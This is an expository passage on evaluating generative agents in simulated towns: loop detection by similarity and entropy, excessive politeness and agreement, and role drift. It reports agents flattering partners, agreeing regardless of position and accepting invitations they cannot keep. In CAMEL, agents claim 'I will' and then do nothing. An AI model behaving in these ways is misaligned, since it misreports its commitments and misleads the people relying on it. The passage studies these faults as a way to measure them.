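The evaluator has to choose how similar two texts must be to count as the same. Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.97 for plans. Their harness treats "Klaus is waking up and completing his morning routine" as the same plan as "Klaus is waking up and getting ready for the day". With a lower threshold, it could treat different plans as the same and make an agent do something inappropriate, and with a higher one it would store needless duplicates. The right threshold depends on the embedding model and the kind of text, so an evaluator should check a few dozen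 pairs by hand first rather than copy 0.97.

Counting shared keywords is simpler. GATSim uses the Jaccard coefficient to search memories, and an evaluator could use it to compare conversations:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard coefficient is the number of keywords that two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The summary of Isabella's first conversation yields five keywords: movie, cinema, three o'clock, coffee shop and half past two. Her second message contains all five and adds the film's title, so the coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83.

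Neither version measures whether a difference matters. If Isabella had written that the show had moved to four o'clock, Sophia would have needed the message, but its embedding would probably have been almost as close to the first conversation as before. The evaluator can use high similarity to find stretches to check, then use the two questions about change and purpose to decide whether each one is a loop. The evaluator should also check whether the harness reuses old answers. In Yu and colleagues' system, Klaus may get up, wash and leave for the library in the same steps on two mornings because the harness copied them from its store.

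The second measure is the entropy of an agent's recent actions, which indicates how varied they are. The evaluator takes a window of recent actions, works out the share p of each kind of action, and calculates

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If an agent alternates between wiping the counter and checking the coffee machine for 20 steps, each action has a share of 1/2. Since log₂ of 1/2 is −1, the entropy is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 bit. If an agent does eight different things three times each in 24 steps, each has a share of 1/8. Since log₂ of 1/8 is −3, the entropy is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. An agent that does the same thing at every step has an entropy of 0.

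This measure ignores the order of the actions, so an agent that repeats the same eight actions in the same order all day scores 3 bits, as high as one that varies the order. A second calculation can detect such cycles by measuring how uncertain the next action is given the previous one.

| Actions in the window | Entropy in bits | Entropy given the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping for 20 steps | 0 | 0 |
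| Two actions alternating for 20 steps | 1 | 0 |
| Eight actions in a fixed order, three times round | 3 | 0 |
| The same eight actions, three times each, in a varied order | 3 | up to about 1.5 |

The last value would approach 3 bits in a very long window, but in 24 steps each action has at most three successors. A low value does not prove that an agent is in a loop, since an agent that sleeps through the night has the lowest possible score (first row).

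The result also depends on what counts as the same action. The printed part of DeepSeek-V3's run contains five crosses, five notes and four lookups. Counting only the kind of call gives an entropy of 1.58 bits, about what three equally frequent actions would give. But every cross involved different organisms and every note had slightly different figures, so counting each complete call as its own action gives 3.81 bits, the highest possible for 14 steps, and hides the loop. In a simulated town, where the model describes actions in free text, the evaluator has to group "sipping coffee" with "drinking coffee" before counting, which the similarity measure can do.

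The length of the window also limits which repetitions an evaluator can detect. Smallville's steps last five to fifteen minutes, so 20 steps cover between 100 minutes and five hours. With that window, an evaluator can see that an agent wipes a counter all morning, but not that it has the same conversation every Tuesday. Detecting longer cycles requires comparing whole days.

A fall in entropy can even be a sign of success. *Project Sid* (2024) put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft and reports that they developed specialised roles without anyone assigning them. An agent that has become a full-time farmer will probably have a narrower range of actions than one that is still trying different activities. An evaluator who treated low entropy as evidence of a loop would wrongly penalise agents that had specialised. It makes more sense to compare each agent's behaviour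 with its own at the same hours on earlier days, and then to check whether its work is still useful, for example whether the farmer's crops still feed anyone.

### How a repetition sustains itself

Language models tend to continue patterns already in their text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this tendency in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested 3,000 sentences, a third from Wikipedia, a third from books and a third random strings of words, and repeated each one 100 times. A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of the words. The probability kept rising with almost every further repetition until it reached a ceiling. It rose faster for ordinary sentences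 than for random strings, because the model gave the ordinary sentences a higher probability to begin with.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models get stuck repeating a sentence because each repetition makes the sentence more likely to appear again. The problem was worst under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, and choosing words with some randomness reduced it. They also reduced it by training the model on artificially repeated sentences with a penalty for continuing the repetition, so the tendency isn't a fixed property of language models.

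Their model was tiny by current standards and had no training in conversation, so its numbers don't apply to the models that run agents today. The comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 in the AI Village suggests that newer models loop less.

Agent harnesses give models many patterns to continue. Smallville's morning prompt lists what Eddy Lin did the day before as numbered items, from his morning routine at seven to getting ready for bed around ten. It then begins his plan for today and stops after "1)". The easiest way to complete this text is to repeat the previous day. That is a reasonable plan for a student with classes, but an errand he has already finished could reappear for the same reason.

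Memory adds a second source of repetition. The Smallville harness stores an agent's own actions as observations, so each visit to the café creates another entry about visiting the café. These entries are relevant when the agent next considers the café, and retrieving them makes them count as recent again. They can also crowd out other memories. Yu and colleagues found that a conversation in the original design required retrieving 30 to 45 events, about 2,000 tokens, and that trivial and repetitive events could make the prompt too long and obscure the key information.

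This can add up quickly. Suppose an agent has one memory of the café and one of the library, and chooses between them with probabilities proportional to the number of memories of each. It is equally likely to choose either at first. If it goes to the café, the harness stores a second café memory, and the probability of going there again rises to 2/3. After eight café visits in a row, the probability is 9/10, even though the café is no better than before. A real model reads its memories instead of counting them, so the numbers would differ, and a memory of having just been to the café could also be a reason to go somewhere else.

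This ambiguity may be why memory helps in some cases and hurts in others. A line recording that Klaus had lunch at twelve can lead the model to conclude that lunch is over. Three lines recording lunches at twelve, half past twelve and one may instead lead it to repeat the pattern. A useful test would be to find when the second effect overtakes the first, using only one saved prompt and several edited copies.

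GATSim's rules for forgetting can also keep a repetition going, because each retrieval extends a memory's life by its full original lifespan. A conversation with a nine-hour lifespan never expires if the harness retrieves it every eight hours, while a similar one that is never retrieved expires after nine. Memories of a repeated topic are therefore among the most likely to survive.

Many harnesses never check whether an activity has achieved its purpose. Plan entries in Smallville don't specify a completion condition. While the agent acts, the harness prompts the model to decide whether to react to something new, but not whether the current activity is still useful.

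Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for a related fault in the program code of task agents. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which an agent's program can keep calling the model, tools or other agents with no effective limit. One of their examples is a planning program that requests a plan from the model, discards any answer it can't read, and tries again. Because the program has no maximum number of attempts, it keeps requesting plans for as long as the model returns unreadable ones.

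IAL-Scan examines code without running it. It translates code from eight common agent frameworks into a uniform description and draws a graph of which steps can lead to which others. It then searches the graph for cycles that contain expensive steps or steps that lengthen the agent's stored text. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle, because a cap on one inner step doesn't stop the outer cycle from starting over.

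Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Its analysis produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5, a language model, helped filter down to 74. After reading the code themselves, the researchers confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. In 26 of them, the decision to stop depended on the model's output, as it does in Smallville's rule for ending conversations. A separate count, by type of fault, includes 14 conversations between several agents with no turn limit.

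The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of the sample, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents loop. The tool finds places where a program could run forever, and Hou and colleagues didn't observe these programs doing so. They also exclude cases in which an agent makes no progress but nothing in the code shows this. Klaus's lunches and Isabella's messages are cases of this kind. Even with a limit on every conversation and a fixed bedtime for every agent, a town's agents can have the same conversation every day until the run ends.

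The surroundings also contribute to repetition. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent in a fixed environment can produce only a finite range of behaviour, and their method relies on this. If nothing new happens in the town, the store of earlier plans eventually covers everything an agent does with its surroundings. They worked with Smallville and with VirtualHome, a simulated household with 115 types of object, mainly using GPT-3.5-turbo. A stronger model might take longer to reach the limit, but its agents would still have the same café, college and shops.

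A limited range of actions isn't a fault in itself, since people in small towns also do much the same things every week. In any fixed town, the number of new actions each agent takes will decline over a long run even if every agent behaves sensibly, so the decline alone doesn't show that an agent is stuck in a loop. Agents also have fewer new events to react to, so a repetition is less likely to be interrupted once it begins.

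### Falling entropy as an early warning

Luo and colleagues attribute failures in their puzzles to two root causes. One is "in-context locking", in which an agent sticks to its early assumptions and habits instead of adjusting them as evidence comes in. The other is a lack of basic ability, such as not knowing how to run a controlled experiment. To support the first explanation, they measured token entropy in runs with Z.ai's GLM-4.5 model. Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, or word fragment. Calculating it requires the model's probabilities, whereas anyone can calculate the entropy of an agent's actions from a log.

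Median token entropy fell during the runs in all three puzzles and rose slightly at the end. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the uncertainty of writing the final answer and take the fall as evidence of locking. The fall alone is weak evidence, because entropy would be expected to fall in a successful run too. Text usually becomes easier to predict as more of it is available, and an agent that has learned the format of its tool calls will also write them with more certainty.

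Luo and colleagues' other tests give better evidence that long runs cause problems. They let GLM-4.5 perform different numbers of experiments, with 32 runs for each setting. In the breeding puzzle, it did best with 25 experiments, the smallest number they tried, and its scores fell with more. In a puzzle about a grid of letters, the score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and was 6.56 with 150. Extra steps didn't reliably help, as one would expect if the agent spent them on its existing habits. But Luo and colleagues also blame the amount of information, so locking may not be the only reason.

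Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, compared command-line agent runs that ended in loops with runs that didn't, a comparison the UltraHorizon result lacks. They calculated the entropy of each action from the probabilities the model gave its tokens. In the runs that ended in loops, this entropy moved away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the first repetition. The loops therefore developed gradually, and a program could detect the danger before the agent started repeating itself.

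The detector uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare a window of recent actions with a baseline from runs without loops. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. If the recent entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the baseline values are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs, compared with about six expected by chance. Because the test uses only the order of the values, a single extreme action can't trigger an alarm.

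Duan and colleagues also tried two interventions. They either adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, or replaced the agent's history with a summary. The table gives the loop rates.

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Changing the temperature reduced loops more than summaries did for both models, but summaries did less harm to the accuracy of strong models. Most loops remained in every case, and for Klear, changing the temperature removed only about a seventh of them. Both methods can be used before an agent gets stuck, whereas a nudge from the harness usually comes afterwards.

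These results come from task agents, which usually have a long record of their own recent actions in the prompt. In Luo and colleagues' puzzles, this record could be up to 200 messages long. By contrast, a Smallville agent choosing its next action sees a short summary of itself and a few retrieved memories, so it has less of its own behaviour to copy. Conversations are the exception, because the harness puts everything the two speakers have said so far into the prompt for each reply. If the mechanism that Xu and colleagues describe does operate in towns, it should therefore appear in long conversations before it appears in daily activities.

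An evaluator without access to the model's probabilities can adapt the detector by calculating the entropy of logged actions and comparing an agent's latest days with its earlier ones. This works only if the earlier days are free of loops. If an agent has been having the same conversation since the second morning, the comparison will find nothing wrong because the baseline already contains the loop. The evaluator then needs another agent with a similar occupation, or a second run of the same town, as the baseline.

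## Excessive politeness and agreement

Descriptions of these simulations use "polite" and "cooperative" for three separate faults. An agent may speak more formally than its relationship with the listener calls for, accept proposals that its character has good reason to refuse, or continue a conversation that has nothing left to settle. Breaking a loop in which two agents keep thanking each other would fix the third fault, but it wouldn't enable either agent to turn down an invitation.

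An agent can have one of these faults without the others. Park and colleagues remark that Smallville's agents can sound too formal in a footnote to a conversation where Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam Moore, the candidate for mayor, and calls him out of touch with the community. Tom's phrasing may be stiff, but he can express an unfriendly opinion, at least about someone who isn't there.

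| Fault | Sign in the log | Another possible cause of the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Formal manners | The agent greets its spouse in the same way as a stranger | A persona that is formal with everyone |
| Inability to refuse | The agent accepts nearly every proposal that clashes with its persona or plans | A persona that stresses hospitality |
| Unended conversation | Many turns follow the last one that adds a fact, a decision or a new question | A persona that enjoys small talk |

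### Measuring the three faults

Mei Lin, an agent in Park and colleagues' simulation, is too formal when she greets her husband John and says goodbye to him. Park and colleagues write that she "often" begins conversations this way but give no count, and the breakfast conversation they print between the couple contains neither a greeting nor a farewell. In it, Mei asks whether their son Eddy has left for school and says how proud she is of him. An evaluator should therefore count greetings and farewells over the whole run before concluding that a couple is too formal.

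A count of polite phrases should include more than hedges. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) uses politeness theory's distinction between positive politeness, such as compliments and signs of interest, and negative politeness, such as hedging to avoid imposing on someone. It found that models relied on negative politeness even where people preferred to build rapport. But Mei asks about John's day and compliments him on the conversation, and a count of hedges would miss these. Her farewell is odd because she says it to her husband, so the table compares spouses with strangers.

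Park and colleagues expected later models to give designers better control over style, but some designers evidently still have to tell agents not to be too polite. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) prints the instructions for a tool that agents use to speak to each other, which include the line "DO NOT BE TOO POLITE AND UNNATURAL".

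Refusals are easier to count, but the refusal rate should cover only proposals that the agent had a reason to decline. The evaluator should mark these before reading the replies. Suppose an agent receives 20 proposals in a week, of which 12 suit its character and its free time. If it refuses one of the other eight, its refusal rate is 12.5 per cent. Dividing by all 20 would give 5 per cent and make the agent look more compliant than it is. The evaluator should count vague replies such as "that sounds interesting" separately.

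Isabella rarely refused ideas for her party, such as the Shakespearean reading and the networking event, but Park and colleagues give no numbers, so we can't calculate her refusal rate. Her character partly explains why she agreed so often. When asked what she was passionate about, she mentioned making people feel welcome and included, and a host like that might well agree to a Shakespeare reading to please a guest. Other personas in the town are similar. Eddy's innate traits are "friendly, outgoing, hospitable", and John "loves to help people". A town of such characters would have a low refusal rate whichever model ran it.

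GATSim provides some evidence that personas are not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues gave their agents different traits and preferences, yet the agents were often too eager to respond to exhibitions and entertainment events, and they barely ever rejected proposals from family members or friends. The paper again gives no count of these cases, and many family proposals should be accepted, such as a request to collect a child from school. The response to public events is better evidence, because an agent whose persona has no interest in exhibitions has no obligation to attend one.

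When a conversation continues past its natural end, the evaluator finds the last turn that adds something and counts the turns after it, called the tail. If Ben and Ana settle on Friday at five in the sixth turn and stop after the fourteenth, the tail is eight turns long. Each side normally says goodbye, so a tail of two or three turns means little. Tails can become very long when a model talks to a copy of itself. In the Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one model's farewells take up 30 to 50 per cent of all turns.

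### Testing the instruction-tuning explanation

Liu and colleagues think instruction tuning probably made their agents compliant, and Park and colleagues think the same of the agents in Smallville. They suggest that the training that makes a model a helpful assistant still affects it when it plays someone else. Neither group tested this. If they are right, a model without instruction tuning should behave differently, models with different tuning should differ from each other, and weakening the assistant role inside a model should make it less accommodating.

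A model without the training, called a base model, has learned only to continue text. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, reply to each other for 25 turns with no prompt or persona. They started each of 50 conversations with a single sentence, and 35 of the 50 fell into repetition. The example they print, which moves from train stations at night to coffee shops and ends in a list of local places where the speaker likes to go, contains no thanks or compliments.

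Repetition therefore doesn't depend on instruction tuning, although the politeness may. These models are only loosely comparable to agents in a simulated town, because they were continuing each other's text, at most 50 tokens at a time, and had no characters to play. A base model might also struggle with the Smallville harness. Eddy's morning prompt ends in an unfinished list, which suits a base model, but other prompts contain a question or require a whole number from 1 to 10.

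The Alignment Forum post examined the same idea at different stages of a model's training, using the intermediate versions of Olmo that its developers publish. Some of the conversations settled into a two-turn cycle of empty assistant phrases, such as thanks, within the first eleven turns. The post considers the theory that a long conversation with itself takes a model so far from its training examples that it goes back to behaving like a base model. If so, tuning would supply the polite words, and the base model's tendency to continue patterns would cause the repetition.

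Models with different training vary widely in how polite and agreeable they are. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Another language model scored every turn from 0 to 1 on several traits. When two copies of Nvidia's Nemotron debated each other, agreement averaged 0.837 and rebuttal only 0.028. For xAI's Grok 4.1, agreement was 0.123 and rebuttal 0.186. A researcher who ran a town on Nemotron might conclude that agents can't disagree, while one who used Grok might never notice excessive agreement. A tuned model can also behave aggressively, as the thefts and arson in one of Akkil and colleagues' fifteen-day worlds suggest.

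How much an agent flatters also depends on its partner. Ko and Geiping found that Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 increased flattery in their partners' turns more than other models did. Most simulated towns, including Smallville, run every resident on the same model or family of models, so a flattering resident mostly meets other flatterers. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay from June 2025, explains how this could push a conversation to an extreme, with each reply slightly strengthening the tendency in the message before it. To take an invented figure, if each reply were 5 per cent warmer than the message before it, the thirtieth reply would be more than four times as warm as the opening message (1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3).

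The most direct test looks inside a model. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, studied models that play the human user in tests of AI assistants. Such simulated users are too cooperative, much like Smallville's residents. The researchers took 720 real dialogues and had Qwen 3.5 9B comment on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They recorded the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing text, and averaged the difference:

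v = mean over dialogues of [ h(user) − h(assistant) ]

Because both comments concern the same dialogue, the topic largely cancels out, and v is left as a direction that points from the assistant role towards the user role. The researchers then pushed the model along this direction while it was writing:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Here α sets the strength of the push, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much a request sounded like a real user's, the unchanged model scored 1.51 and the model at α = 0.3 scored 3.76. An equal push in the opposite direction lowered the score to 1.05. The push also affected how often the model predicted that a user would give up. Given real eight-turn dialogues, the unchanged model predicted this in 48 per cent of them, and the strongest push raised the figure to 67 per cent.

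The researchers also compared v with the directions for 20 traits typical of an assistant. Most pointed the opposite way, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". This supports Park and colleagues' explanation, since accommodating behaviour seems to belong to the assistant role that the model takes by default. However, the similarities were modest, and "deferential" and "patient" pointed towards the user. The experiment also compared two roles within a tuned model, not a tuned model with its base version, so it doesn't show that tuning created the difference.

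Pushing harder mostly made the model impatient rather than realistic. At α = 0.3, about 15 per cent of its predictions had the user leaving after the first turn. In simulated tutoring sessions, the push exaggerated the prompted behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real students, and Jeong and colleagues warn that it may obscure differences between individual users. A simulated town that used this method could end up with 25 curt residents instead of 25 agreeable ones.

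Further training on top of instruction tuning has had mixed results. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (Krabbe and Shi, 2026) trained two small instruction-tuned models on social media posts and dialogues with personality labels, but they became no better at playing different personalities. Krabbe and Shi blame the quality and relevance of the training data, so better data might work. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) had more success training on 57,000 human judgements of agents' individual steps, such as planning and choosing an action. The agents became better at coordinating and interacting, but they did not necessarily refuse more often. People may well prefer pleasant agents, and training on human preferences is the usual explanation for flattery in language models.

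### When a goodbye has no effect

An agent's goodbye does not end the conversation if the harness passes it to the other agent and requests a reply. Instruction tuning can explain the reply's courteous tone, but the agent replies because there is no rule for ending the conversation.

In *CAMEL* (2023), two agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo worked on tasks together, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye without making progress. The agents sometimes wrote that they were stuck, but this didn't help, because every message kept the conversation going. The prompts made the problem worse by requiring the agent that carried out instructions to end each solution with a request for the next instruction.

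The designers gave the instructing agent a code word that ended the chat when the task was complete. They also stopped any conversation that went three rounds without an instruction or reached 40 messages. The 40-message limit saves money because the model rereads all the earlier messages each time it writes a new one. A conversation of 40 messages requires 780 such readings (0 + 1 + … + 39), and one of 80 messages requires 3,160, about four times as many.

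*MARG* (2024), a system in which several agents write a review of a scientific paper, had a similar problem after the agents finished their work. The leading agent thanked the others for their cooperation, they replied "you're welcome", and it thanked them for their responses. These exchanges usually ended in identical messages, so the harness could detect them by checking for exact duplicates. In a town simulation, where residents phrase their farewells more freely, an evaluator would need the similarity measures used for other loops.

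Anthropic published the best-known example in May 2025 in the system card, a report released with its model Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness, then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved to spiritual themes, and some consisted of emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this.

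When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but they usually reached a natural close before the spiritual phase. It seems that the gratitude came from the model, while much of the length of the earlier conversations came from the harness, which required more turns even when the agents had nothing left to say.

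A role in the prompt only partly protects against this. When Anthropic gave the model a specific task or role in automated tests, the model still reached the same spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions. Smallville's conversations were probably much shorter, but a resident's persona is also just a role in a prompt.

The most common topics are different in later Claude models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic in 200 self-conversations for each of several models. The topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations), "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (about 46 per cent) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50 per cent). A filter that searches logs for the spiritual vocabulary of 2025 would therefore miss newer models' conversations,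 but the length of the tail doesn't depend on the topic.

Such conversations also happen outside laboratories. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with email, a chat service and access to files could fall into conversational loops that used up resources.

In Smallville, either agent can end a conversation, but this rule works only if the model uses it, and models differ in how readily they do. Real users had left every dialogue that Jeong and colleagues used, but GPT-5.4 predicted that the user would give up in 26 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A simulated town running on GPT-5.4 might therefore need a fixed limit on turns, while Smallville's rule might be enough for one running on Gemini 3 Flash.

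### How agreement leads to other failures

An agent that accepts every invitation will break promises even if its memory is perfect. Suppose Ben has five free evenings and accepts ten invitations, each for a random one of those evenings. On average, the invitations fall on about 4.5 different evenings. He can attend only one event per evening, so he breaks about 5.5 of his ten promises. An agent that checked its calendar and declined any invitation that clashed would attend just as many events without breaking a promise.

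In the list of commitments, Ben's absences would look like failures of memory or planning. The evaluator can identify such cases by adding a column that records whether the agent already had plans for the agreed time when it said yes. If it did, a better retrieval rule won't fix the problem.

Agents can also agree to a task and then not do it. *CAMEL* reports that the agent that was supposed to carry out instructions sometimes replied with little more than "I will" and did nothing. An agent can make such promises without consequence if the harness never checks whether it keeps them. Politeness may also explain why the parents in GATSim each left a task to the other, but Liu and colleagues' account doesn't make clear whether courtesy or vague wording was to blame.

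Agreement can affect an agent's stated opinions as well as its calendar. In Smallville, Tom tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community and has a good chance of becoming mayor. John later tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and their friend Yuriko have agreed to vote for Sam because they like his platform. But Tom also tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam. He may have changed his mind, John may be wrong, or Park and colleagues may have taken the conversations from different runs. The same contradiction would also appear if Tom's opinions depended on the listener, so it is worth comparing what an agent says about one subject to different people.

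Ko and Geiping measured changes in agents' positions by giving each agent a questionnaire after every turn. Agents running on Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they had to argue. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. Agents can go further and take over their partner's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) saw this more often once a conversation had lasted seven or more agent turns.

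Isabella's claim to be very interested in literature may have come from her stored replies to the Shakespeare proposal. It may also have had little to do with her memories, since the interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, and a model that tends to agree may say yes to that whatever character it is playing. The rest of her answer, about promoting creativity and innovation in her community, seems more related to the networking event than to Shakespeare.

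An evaluator could separate the two explanations by questioning two copies of Isabella at the end of the run, one with all its memories and one without the entries about the party suggestions. If only the copy with all its memories claims an interest in literature, the suggestions changed her. The evaluator should also ask both copies about something nobody in Smallville has mentioned, such as beekeeping. If Isabella claims a strong interest in that too, her answer about literature is weak evidence that she changed over those two days.

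## Measuring drift from the assigned role

People who lose a job or quarrel with a neighbour behave differently afterwards, and residents of a simulated town should too. Isabella's new interest in literature is therefore role drift only if nothing that happened to her justifies it. The evaluator has to check whether the agent's experiences justify each difference between its first day and its last.

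### When a change is growth

An evaluator can settle most cases of possible role drift by asking whether the change follows from events the agent went through and whether it shows in the agent's actions as well as its words.

Xiao, Yin and Shan (2023), in *Simulating Public Administration Crisis*, produced a change that meets both criteria. They filled an island town with more than a hundred GPT-3.5 agents, simulated a lead leak from the desalination plant into the water, and ran the town until the authorities had dealt with it. Then they put the same agents into an uncontaminated town twice, once with their memories of the leak and once with only their memories from before it. In both runs, four agents had secret instructions to spread a rumour about polluted water.

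The rumour reached 23.4 per cent of the town whose residents remembered the leak and 7.4 per cent of the town whose residents didn't. Visits to the desalination plant rose by 125 per cent in the first town, while the second town's residents ignored the plant. The runs were meant to differ in their starting memories, so the memory of the leak probably explains the change in where people went as well as the rumour's wider spread. Xiao and colleagues give only one figure for each condition, though, so chance may account for part of the gap.

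The other combinations are harder to judge. The examples in the table are invented, apart from the leak.

| | The change shows in conduct | The change shows only in words |
|---|---|---|
| **Events explain it** | Growth: residents who lived through a lead leak check the plant when they hear a rumour | Possible growth: Ben says after an illness that he wants to drink less, but nobody has offered him a beer yet |
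| **No event explains it** | Drift: a shy librarian starts giving a party every night | Drift in self-description, if it lasts: the librarian calls herself outgoing and still avoids everyone |

An evaluator shouldn't dismiss a change that appears only in words. Ben, for example, has had no chance to act on his resolution. The evaluator can wait for one, or create one in a copy of the town by having a friend invite him to the bar.

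To trace a change in an agent's behaviour to its cause, the evaluator should find an earlier event in the log and check in the saved prompts that the model received it. Asking the agent isn't enough, because a language model will generate a reason for almost any behaviour. The event also has to be big enough to explain the change, so a single chat about the weather wouldn't account for a farmer giving up farming.

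Some apparent changes are only measurement noise. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) uses the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, and first tests whether an agent's scores after a life event fall outside the "noise floor", the range in which they vary anyway. For example, if an agent answers the extraversion questions ten times on the first morning, its scores might fall between 3.1 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3.4 a week later would not be evidence of change because it is within that range, but a score of 4.3 would need an explanation.

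The same study then compares the direction and size of the change with what psychologists have found in people after the same event. This check works well for a whole town but poorly for a single resident. Some people become more sociable after a divorce and some less, so an agent that departs from the human average may still have changed for a good reason. If all 25 residents depart from it in the same direction, the model is more likely to be the cause.

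The speed of a change doesn't show whether it is growth or drift, because a persona can fade slowly for no good reason and a bereavement can change someone overnight. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes a character whose mental states build up gradually in response to a conversation from one that changes abruptly because a user enters a prompt designed to break it. That distinction matters for a different question, whether the character at the end is continuous with the one at the start.

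### Two profiles side by side

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a simulation to record how agents rewrite their own descriptions. Its 25 agents live in a desert on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent loses one, two or three units of water per tick, depending on the experiment, and dies when it runs out. A machine at the centre produces about 37 units per tick. The 25 agents together need 25 units per tick at the lowest rate and 75 at the highest, so there is not enough water for everyone at the two higher rates. At each tick, an agent chooses one of eight actions, such as moving, talking, trading or attacking a neighbour for water.

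Every agent starts with a profile of its values, personality, goals and "moral boundaries", the things the character refuses to do. The characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. Kael, a former water engineer, will not poison or sabotage a well. The researchers designed Mire, at the ruthless end, as a test case with no moral boundaries.

The harness keeps a fixed copy of the profile and a second copy that the model can edit only during reflections. The two start out identical. As in Smallville, a reflection starts when an importance threshold is reached. The model then receives both profiles and the agent's most important memories. The prompt instructs it to revise the editable profile only if these experiences have changed the agent, and adds that most reflections change nothing. Both profiles also appear in the prompt at every tick, so an agent can't lose its persona just because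 the text is no longer in its context.

The finished harness takes a snapshot of the editable profile every five ticks and once more at the end, whether or not the agent has revised it. A log of revisions would include only the agents that changed, but the snapshots also show how many agents stayed the same and what each agent's profile contained when it died.

The pilot study consisted of nine runs of up to 300 ticks, three at each level of water loss. Agents added 111 moral boundaries, and the largest group, 27 (24 per cent), concerned self-deception. Sela, a teacher searching the desert for her lost students, added "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid". The prompts never use the word "self-deception", but they ask the model to compare an earlier and a later version of a self, which encourages writing about honesty with oneself. Ng and colleagues warn against treating the additions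 as evidence of introspection.

The most detailed case from Ng and colleagues is Hale, a water trader who exploits scarcity. In one run the model revised his profile five times, and the last version describes him as "capable of self-deception". According to one of his new boundaries, he has failed the earlier ones by reorganising his activities rather than by a clear choice. Because this refers to his own past, part of the change can probably pass the question about events. The published account doesn't show that he acted differently afterwards, and he never completed a trade in that run. Ng and colleagues say that they measure edits to self-description, not conduct. Their simulation logs every action and lets agents break their own boundaries, so a later study could check whether an agent that renounces force stops attacking people.

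When counting edits, the program treats a removed line and an added line as one revised boundary only if their text is nearly the same, with a Jaccard coefficient of at least 0.8 and a similar score for the order of the characters or words. If "I will not kill someone who is no threat to me" becomes "I will not kill or harm someone who is no threat to me", the two lines share 11 of 13 distinct words, so the coefficient is 0.85 and the program counts one revision. "I will not betray someone who trusted me" and "I will not lie to someone who trusted me" share only 7 of 10 distinct words, so the program counts them as separate boundaries.

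A correct count of characters' boundaries can still overstate how much their morals have changed. In one of the pilot runs with the lowest water loss, the ruthless characters ended with nine more boundaries than they started with. After the researchers merged paraphrases and sorted the rest by content, the net gain in boundaries that protect other people was one.

A separate experiment varied the reflection threshold. Each run lasted 40 ticks, at the middle level of water loss.

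| Reflection threshold | Agents that changed their profile | Average tick of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 10 |

Measured drift therefore depends on the harness's reflection threshold. To reach 150 points within 40 ticks, an agent has to record memories worth an average of 3.75 points per tick. On the scale in the agents' instructions, an ordinary move is worth 3 and a meeting or trade offer 5, so only agents that have eventful lives or score their memories generously get the chance to revise their profiles. Two towns with different thresholds can't be compared by the share of residents that changed. The number of revisions per reflection would be a fairer measure.

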